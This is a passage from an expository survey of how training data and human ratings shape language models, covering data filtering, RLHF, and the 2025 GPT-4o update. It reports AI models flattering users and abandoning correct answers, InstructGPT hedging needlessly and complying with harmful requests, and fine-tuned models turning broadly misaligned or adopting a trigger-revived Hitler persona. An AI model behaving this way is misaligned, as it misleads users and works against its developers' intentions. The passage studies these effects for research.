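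The clearest recent measurements come from Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages. They trained one model on web text filtered only by rules and removal of duplicates, and another on the 10 per cent of that text that scored highest on a multilingual version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

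| Test | Rules only | Best tenth by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| School science, in English (ARC) | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| Finishing everyday descriptions, in English (HellaSwag) | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 40.9% | 41.2% |
| Average of nine tests | 38.5% | 41.4% |

The gain in school science is large for a change that adds no data or computing power to the training run. The filter selects text resembling lessons, so one would expect it to help there. Scores on everyday descriptions and logic hardly improved. Similarly, Nait Saada and colleagues found that no trusted set was best for every test, and that each tended to help with tests that resembled it.

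So the case for a classifier depends on which tests developers care about. Developers often choose their filters by test results, which makes the tests part of the certification. For example, Turki and colleagues' trusted texts include questions from MMLU and INCLUDE, two collections of exam questions that are also among their tests. Better scores on those tests are therefore weaker evidence that the filter finds good text in general. YouTube's use of watch time raised the same problem.

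Larger models seem to gain less, although the experiments aren't directly comparable. Sabolčec and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and varied only the last 63 billion. The average score was 52.9 per cent with rules alone and 53.2 per cent with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at their tasks.

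Stranisci and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity filters reduce a model's unsafe output but lower its scores on standard tests. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off. A word list that removes medical articles along with pornography is harder to defend, because a classifier applied to the whole page could remove the pornography with fewer such losses. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists at all.

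Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using quality classifiers mainly to remove bad text on a large scale, rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset. This would also do less harm to unusual but worthwhile writing. If developers discard only the worst-scoring tenth of pages, a rural school newspaper that scores ten points below an urban one will usually stay in the dataset, but it may have little chance of being included if they keep only the best-scoring tenth.

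### English standards for other languages

Most languages have too little text certified as good, so researchers have tried using quality standards from other languages. Seto and colleagues trained a classifier on DCLM's English examples only and used it to filter French, German and Chinese web pages. The classifier could be used across languages because they first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. Filtering improved the performance of models trained on these pages by 2 to 4 per cent.

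Turki and colleagues filtered French text with a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. The model trained on that text did slightly better on average than one trained on text filtered by a French-trained classifier. They take this as evidence that high-quality text has similar features across languages, but they acknowledge that the classifier may have learned formatting, since trusted texts such as instructions and encyclopedia articles have a similar layout in every language.

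Sabolčec and colleagues extended the standards of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM to more than 100 languages in four steps:

1. They took a random sample of about 5 million web pages in 100 languages.
2. A language model translated the pages into English.
3. The English classifiers scored the translations.
4. A small network learned to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages.

A classifier made this way could pass American ideas of what is educational on to every other language. The researchers tested for this with questions about regional and cultural knowledge. On one such test, CulturalBench, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 61.6 per cent with the translated FineWeb-Edu standard, 61.4 per cent with a classifier trained on trusted texts in many languages, and 59.3 per cent with one trained on English pages alone. Some results for single countries mean very little. The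 two scores reported for France, 64.3 and 57.1 per cent, would differ by one answer if the test had 14 questions about France.

The researchers conclude that the translation step doesn't add a cultural bias, provided the English classifier has none. That condition is hard to verify. The CulturalBench results can't show whether selecting "educational" pages removes knowledge of local customs, because every filtered model in that comparison used a classifier and none used rules alone. On INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge with exam questions, the larger model scored 38.0 per cent with rules alone and 38.2 per cent with the FineWeb-Edu standard, so the filter did no visible harm there. But exam questions cover the kind of regional knowledge that appears in textbooks, which a filter for educational text is likely to keep.

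Seto and colleagues' work suggests that the source of the text matters as well as the filter. They compared two collections of educational text made in the same way, one from Chinese web pages and one from English pages translated into Chinese. Models trained on the Chinese pages did better on a Chinese exam, apparently because the English pages covered some of the exam's topics poorly.

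## Preference ratings for chat assistants

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which often isn't what a user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. This was a plausible continuation, because web pages contain lists of writing exercises. To make the model answer such requests, developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The precedent for training assistants this way is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

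### From a ranking to a score

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in four steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The new model wrote between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 requests, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score.
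4. The chat model answered another 31,000 requests. The reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

Nobody rated the answers in the fourth step, so the contractors' judgement influenced those answers only through the reward model. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learns from the pairs. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives every item a hidden strength and treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of those strengths. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

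$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Solving the formula for the score gap gives ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the win rate. A win rate of 73 per cent means a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, a gap of 1.7.

The reward model is trained with log loss, using the rater's choice as the label. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so OpenAI could shift every score by the same amount to make the answers written by its contractors average zero.

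### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. As in the Wikipedia project on personal attacks, the client's own answers set the standard. OpenAI's researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time, though they didn't apply this cut-off strictly. The researchers couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge.

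When contractors labelled InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, because this was "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues didn't put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they hadn't settled which ones, since a request that is dangerous in one product may be useful in another. Consistent with the training instructions, InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

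Contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time if ties are ignored and neither answer is favoured in advance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.45, close to the figure for Wikipedia insults. If every pair of answers split the raters in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 73 per cent would correspond to a win rate of about 84 per cent for the more popular answer. A second group of contractors, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3 per cent.

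The researchers also checked whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by the groups they were trained on and 69.6 per cent of choices by the group left out. The drop was small, but the group left out still came from the same pool of contractors. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35 and nearly all had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. More than 96 per cent of the training material was in English.

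By most of OpenAI's measures, the method worked well. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it also tended to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this tendency came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about what is known.

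### How the majority's favourite can lose

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money. No one took a majority vote, but the reward model still has to combine different people's choices, because it gives each answer one score. An example shows the rule it follows. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank answer A over B over C, the other 40 per cent rank B over C over A, and the developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair.

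| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it would win any head-to-head vote. But the loss is smallest when the predicted wins of each answer i add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \text{total of } i\text{'s win rates}$$

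With C's score set at 0, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer it to A, when only 40 per cent do. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank answers by average win rate whenever all pairs are equally common and the scores can take any value. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people choosing a colour, and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

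B is a defensible compromise, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last. But nobody chose this rule, and its result depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If the developers leave out C, which almost no one wants, A leads B by 0.41.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent who favour A falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters with a stake in the outcome a reason to misreport their preferences.

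According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), other researchers have shown that RLHF does follow the majority when each comparison has only one rater. That sounds reassuring, because it describes much of InstructGPT's data. But the majority in question is then a majority of one. If a different random rater judged each pair in the example, B would win both its comparisons 40 per cent of the time and A would win both 36 per cent of the time. (In the remaining cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

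The next stage of training makes a small lead matter much more. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a fully optimised model ends up always giving the answer with the highest fitted score. Developers hold the model back with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the simplest version of InstructGPT's training, the model maximises

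$$r(\text{answer}) - \beta \log \frac{\text{new probability}}{\text{old probability}}$$

and at the optimum each answer's old probability is multiplied by a number proportional to e^(r/β). OpenAI set β at 0.02. B's lead of 0.3 would then multiply its odds against A by several million. Actual training stops well short of that optimum, but it pushes the same way, and the 60 per cent who preferred A would see their favourite less and less.

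### Strong feelings and hidden groups

Choices between answers, like those between kidney patients, count weak and strong preferences equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poor students pay for college. Suppose that 80 per cent of customers gain one point of benefit from an answer that omits the grant, and 20 per cent lose ten points. The average customer is then 1.2 points worse off, but raters prefer that answer four to one, and the reward model scores it 1.4 higher.

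Collecting more pairwise comparisons wouldn't reveal that the raters fall into two groups. Suppose half the raters rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, and B is the compromise answer. If half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, every pair still splits 50 to 50, but the compromise is A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify such groups in general, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI's contractors produced longer rankings, but OpenAI split them into pairs to compute the training loss.

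Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters were told to pick the more helpful and honest answer and others the one that didn't go along with a harmful request. A model trained on both parts has no record of which instruction applied. Suppose a recipe for poison would score 3 with the first raters and −3 with the second, and a polite change of subject would score 0 with both. Both answers average 0, but the recipe has a far wider range. When the researchers penalised wide ranges, the reward model was much less likely to favour harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

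A reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order to the one every rater chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof of this by Ge and colleagues for reward models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. Each weight affects every comparison, so the weights that fit the ratings best overall can reverse the raters' order for two nearly identical answers. Modern reward models are neural networks, which have more freedom to fit each case, so this is probably a smaller problem in practice than averaging across groups.

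### An audit of the values in preference data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the human values in such datasets. They reviewed 120 articles, mostly from philosophy and ethics journals, and sorted the values discussed in them into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from hh-rlhf. After several rounds of discussion, they independently labelled 200 of the same texts, and their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. People who checked 500 of its results judged 84 per cent correct.

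The table gives the two most common categories overall and the rarest. WebGPT contains questions with answers from a model that could search the web, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

| Value | hh-rlhf, chosen answers | hh-rlhf, rejected answers | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
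| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the data favour useful information over social and civic values, and worry that models trained on them will handle questions of justice or empathy poorly. But the shares for chosen and rejected answers are almost identical, and a reward model learns from the difference between the two, so it has little to learn from these categories. The audit therefore seems to measure what people talked to the chatbot about more than what the raters preferred.

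The examples support this reading. In one text in the justice category, a user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" The text is clearly about rights, but the reply does little to defend them. In another, filed under wisdom and knowledge, a user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the assistant names the United States military, which is not a branch. The classifier also received at most 128 tokens of each text, so in long conversations its input may not have included the answer that the rater judged. For WebGPT, the researchers used the first answer of each pair, whether or not the rater had preferred it, and the part of Alpaca GPT-4 they used had no comparisons.

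Obi and colleagues acknowledge that many texts express several values, that their categories are mainly Western, and that a different set of categories would give different results. The manual reading may be more useful than the percentages, because it found chosen answers that a model should not imitate, such as a reply that complied with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women.

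### Raters who prefer agreement

If raters like answers that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chat assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it.

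To see whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model whose scores were weighted sums of these features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of the raters' choices in new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

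Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though the effect was modest. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. The study can't prove that raters chose answers because they agreed with the user, since those answers may also have had other qualities that GPT-4 wasn't asked about. Even a small preference for agreement matters, however, when later training rewards the answers that score highest.

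A second experiment tested agreement against accuracy. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher in 45 per cent of cases.

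Crowd workers, too, usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistaken belief belonged to an imaginary user, so the workers weren't being flattered themselves, but they couldn't always tell which reply was true and had no internet access to check. The persuasive replies were also unusually good, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows more about what raters may accept from a chatbot that is very good at flattery than about how often the chatbots of 2023 fooled them.

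Training on such ratings had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, and the reduction was larger when the reward model's input began with a request for truthful answers.

### The GPT-4o update

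On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and whether they follow the company's published rules for its models. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone,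 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in the weight given to users' thumbs ratings can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. With 30 per cent of the weight on thumbs ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.1. With 40 per cent, it trails by 0.2. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published neither its weights nor a description of the main signal. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

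Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. As with YouTube's watch time, OpenAI was judging the system partly by the same kind of behaviour it had used as a label, so a model that had learned to please users would pass. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Although OpenAI's published rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy, it had no launch test for it. It later promised to add one, and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics were good.

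### When in training it appears

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence about the causes of sycophancy. The researchers tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, covering every available stage from pretraining to release. Models that had only been pretrained largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training showed this behaviour. When the user suggested another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

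That fits the idea that developers teach models to give in, but it doesn't show that preference ratings are the cause, because later training also includes imitating written answers. Yao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sycophancy with different origins, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. The distinction may also explain why earlier researchers found some sycophancy in pretrained models.

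Sycophancy is hard to measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and identified five main ways of measuring it, but none of the work reviewed evaluated whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This matters because an assistant should sometimes change its mind. If a user objects to a diagnosis and turns out to be a doctor, giving way may be sensible, but a test that counts every reversal as flattery would penalise it.

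### Asking different people

One response is to recruit a wider range of raters. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers in their own conversations with 21 language models. Community Alignment, from 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Its answers were generated to express different values, since raters can't choose a point of view that none of the answers takes.

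Individual raters still certify the answers in both datasets, but these raters come from many more places than InstructGPT's contractors did. In PRISM the raters are also the users, so they know what they meant by their questions. That should reduce misunderstandings, but it won't reduce flattery, because users are now rating the answers that flatter them.

A broader sample also doesn't settle how to combine people's choices. If 60 per cent of a perfectly representative sample prefers answer A and the rest ranks it last, a single Bradley–Terry score can still put another answer, B, first. Developers who record who gave each rating can instead train a model for a particular group, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022. They warned that someone would still have to decide whose preferences to use, and that a model made for one group can affect everyone else.

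### Written principles and expert rubrics

Another response is to replace most raters with a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices become labels for the reward model. People set the standard by writing the principles, and the model certifies each pair against it. According to Sharma and colleagues, by the time of Claude 2 Anthropic used human ratings for helpfulness and a model's ratings for harmlessness. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

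This makes the standard public, unlike the private judgements of 40 contractors, and developers can change it without hiring anyone. Sharma and colleagues' experiment suggests that written instructions affect a model's judgement, since a single request for truthfulness made Claude 2's reward model less favourable to sycophantic answers, though it didn't make the model reliable. On the hardest misconceptions, picking the best of 4,096 answers with the ordinary reward model gave a sycophantic one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

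A model that applies the same principle to a million pairs will repeat the same mistake wherever it misapplies that principle, and its labels will still look very consistent. It may also pass on other traits of its own, which researchers study through experiments on model-written training data. Principles can also conflict. "Be kind" and "be honest" favour different responses to a bad poem, and the choice is left to the model unless the people who wrote the principles have ranked them.

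Expert rubrics are more specific. A specialist lists what a good answer to a given request should contain and how many points each item is worth. For a question about a sudden severe headache, a doctor might give five points for advising emergency care, two for asking about other symptoms and minus four for recommending a painkiller and a nap. A model usually marks answers against this list, so the specialist certifies the standard but usually not the individual answers. Developers can use these marks as a reward in training. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by 262 doctors.

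Rubrics address a weakness that Sharma and colleagues found in crowd workers, who couldn't always tell a well-written falsehood from the truth. But they are expensive and work best where experts largely agree. The points are also value judgements, since a doctor who deducts ten for false reassurance will train a more cautious assistant than one who deducts two. And a rubric can penalise only the faults its author thought of. If the user in the example insists that the headache is nothing, an assistant that advises emergency care and then agrees that it's probably nothing still gets its five points, unless the doctor has included an item about giving in to the user.

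## Experiments that change the training data and measure the behaviour

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update didn't isolate a cause. To do that, researchers train copies of one model on datasets that differ in one respect and compare how the copies behave. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small dataset, because pretraining a new model for every dataset costs far more.

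### Insecure code with and without a reason

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without warning the user. The fine-tuned model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, usually in harmful ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original dataset and its two controls.

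| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary help with code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as a security class | The same insecure code | No |

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the better estimate.

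The secure dataset rules out programming examples alone as the cause. The educational dataset is more informative because its labels are identical to those in the insecure dataset. A reviewer who looked only at the code would have to accept or reject both, yet the two datasets produced different models. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant who gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user probably has bad intentions, whereas one who supplies it for a class need not. If so, training on the insecure dataset makes the model more like an assistant with bad intentions, which would also give bad medical advice. On this view, the purpose stated in a request affects what the model learns from the answer.

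The control can't fully establish this, because the educational requests differ in two ways: users give a good reason and ask openly for insecure code. A dataset in which users asked for insecure code without giving a reason would help to separate their effects.

The educational dataset, which first seemed harmless, also caused some misalignment in later experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dickson (2025) found it made open models significantly more misaligned, though less so than the insecure dataset did. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the original datasets. After training on the educational version, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a sentence about preparing materials for a class, the average rose to 7.1 per cent. Models trained on secure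 code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o averaged only 0.3 per cent with the classroom wording. In GPT-4.1, then, the educational purpose stated in the training data had partly confined the bad behaviour to classroom-like requests.

### How well the result holds up

Schreiber and Goldstein trained separate versions of GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. They counted a model as affected only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code, which accounts for any damage from fine-tuning itself. The original finding held for GPT-4o. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both of two training runs, and three more showed it in one.

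Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. That figure was calculated from only 13 models and depends heavily on the few above 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight open models on 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original experiments had also found a pronounced effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It seems too early to treat size as the deciding factor.

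Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding skill before they became significantly misaligned. They conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. But they counted a copy as safe if its difference from its secure counterpart wasn't statistically significant, so a small difference could go undetected. Early stopping failed when they trained models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could keep 90 per cent of the skill while avoiding misalignment. Advice that endangers patients is close to what the misalignment test measures, so this result is less surprising than the one for code.

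Superficial features of the data can also change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length was the main reason a few well-behaved training examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Some harmless datasets have a similar effect to insecure code. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning a model on two sets of harmless preferences, one about aesthetics and one about toilet humour. Afterwards, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0 per cent in an earlier experiment with misaligned code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune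 recorder solos, caused misalignment, but training on popular ones did not. They suggest that the model associates odd tastes with bad intentions. That would preserve the original explanation but make it harder to refute, since almost any dataset that causes misalignment could be said to suggest bad intentions.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If training on insecure code does less harm when the prompt asks for it, developers could add such requests on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. They put an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour before every training example, then test the model without the instruction.

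The researchers' simplest experiment used maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits when trained on these examples. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

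A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches why this might work. Training closes the gap between what the model already does under the instruction and what the examples show. Some fraction k of the change carries over when the instruction is removed:

$$\text{change} = k \times (\text{rate in the examples} - \text{rate under the instruction before training})$$

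Suppose the instruction to speak Spanish already produces Spanish 95 per cent of the time and capitals 2 per cent of the time, and every training example has both. If k is 0.8, training raises the use of Spanish by 4 percentage points and of capitals by 78. If k is small, capitals, the wanted habit, hardly carry over either. That may be why GPT-4.1 learned capitals less well with the Spanish instruction than without it, though a smaller Qwen model did not have this problem.

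The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, including insecure code and the unpopular tastes. Misaligned answers became much rarer in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. To check whether any extra instruction would do the same, they compared two similarly worded instructions. Telling the model that its code often had a subtle error prevented misalignment, but telling it only that users often asked it for code did not.

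Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment often comes back when a prompt resembles the one used in training. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers under instructions as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. They also trained models on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so under ordinary conditions, but they did so almost every time when the training instruction was restored. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could trigger the behaviour.

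*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts revive more of the behaviour when they put the network in an internal state close to the one produced by the training instruction. Similarity of internal states predicts this effect better than similarity of wording. Developers can use it to choose test prompts, but they can't test every prompt a user might write.

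### Marking bad text instead of deleting it

An earlier experiment, reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), also put information about quality next to the training text. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. A toxicity classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a "good" marker before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The models learned from all the sentences. To generate text, the researchers prompted the models with the "good" marker.

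In effect, the model learns one distribution for text marked good, P(text | good), and another for text marked bad, P(text | bad), and developers generate text only from the first. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers.

The researchers also tried deleting the worst documents. Deletion reduced unwanted output nearly as well as marking did, and for badly formatted program code it did slightly better. But when the aim was to keep out personal details or badly formatted code, deletion moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. The researchers used closeness to GPT-3 as a rough measure of general ability, which marking mostly preserved. Marking also worked better when it began early. On personal details, a model trained with markers throughout had an unwanted-content score of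 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that received feedback only in the second half of training.

The programs that marked the training text also produced these scores, so the test wouldn't penalise errors the models had learned from them. The same problem arose when researchers trained and tested models with Perspective. The toxicity classifier used here had learned from Jigsaw's Civil Comments labels. The models also remained open to attack. When another language model searched for prompts that produced toxic replies, the scores of the models under attack were still rising after ten rounds.

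### A preference passed on through numbers

Markers and filters both depend on a program that can recognise a bad example. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case in which no single example looks bad. They called it subliminal learning, and it matters because developers now often train one model on text written by another. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

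1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without mentioning cats.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named cats more often than it had before training.

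Cloud and colleagues found that this happened when student and teacher came from the same starting model, and generally not when they came from different ones. They also proved that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever that output is about.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its answer to number questions is u + v and its liking for cats is v, and both weights start at 0. A teacher with v raised to 1 now answers 1 to number questions. A student trained to give that answer adjusts both weights equally, since both affect it, and ends with u = 0.5 and v = 0.5. It has acquired half the teacher's liking for cats from numbers alone. Now take a student whose network is set up differently, so that its answer to number questions is u − v. It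 learns to answer 1 by moving to u = 0.5 and v = −0.5, and ends up liking cats less. (In the experiment above, an instruction gave the teacher its preference and its weights never changed, so the proof applies to that case only by analogy.)

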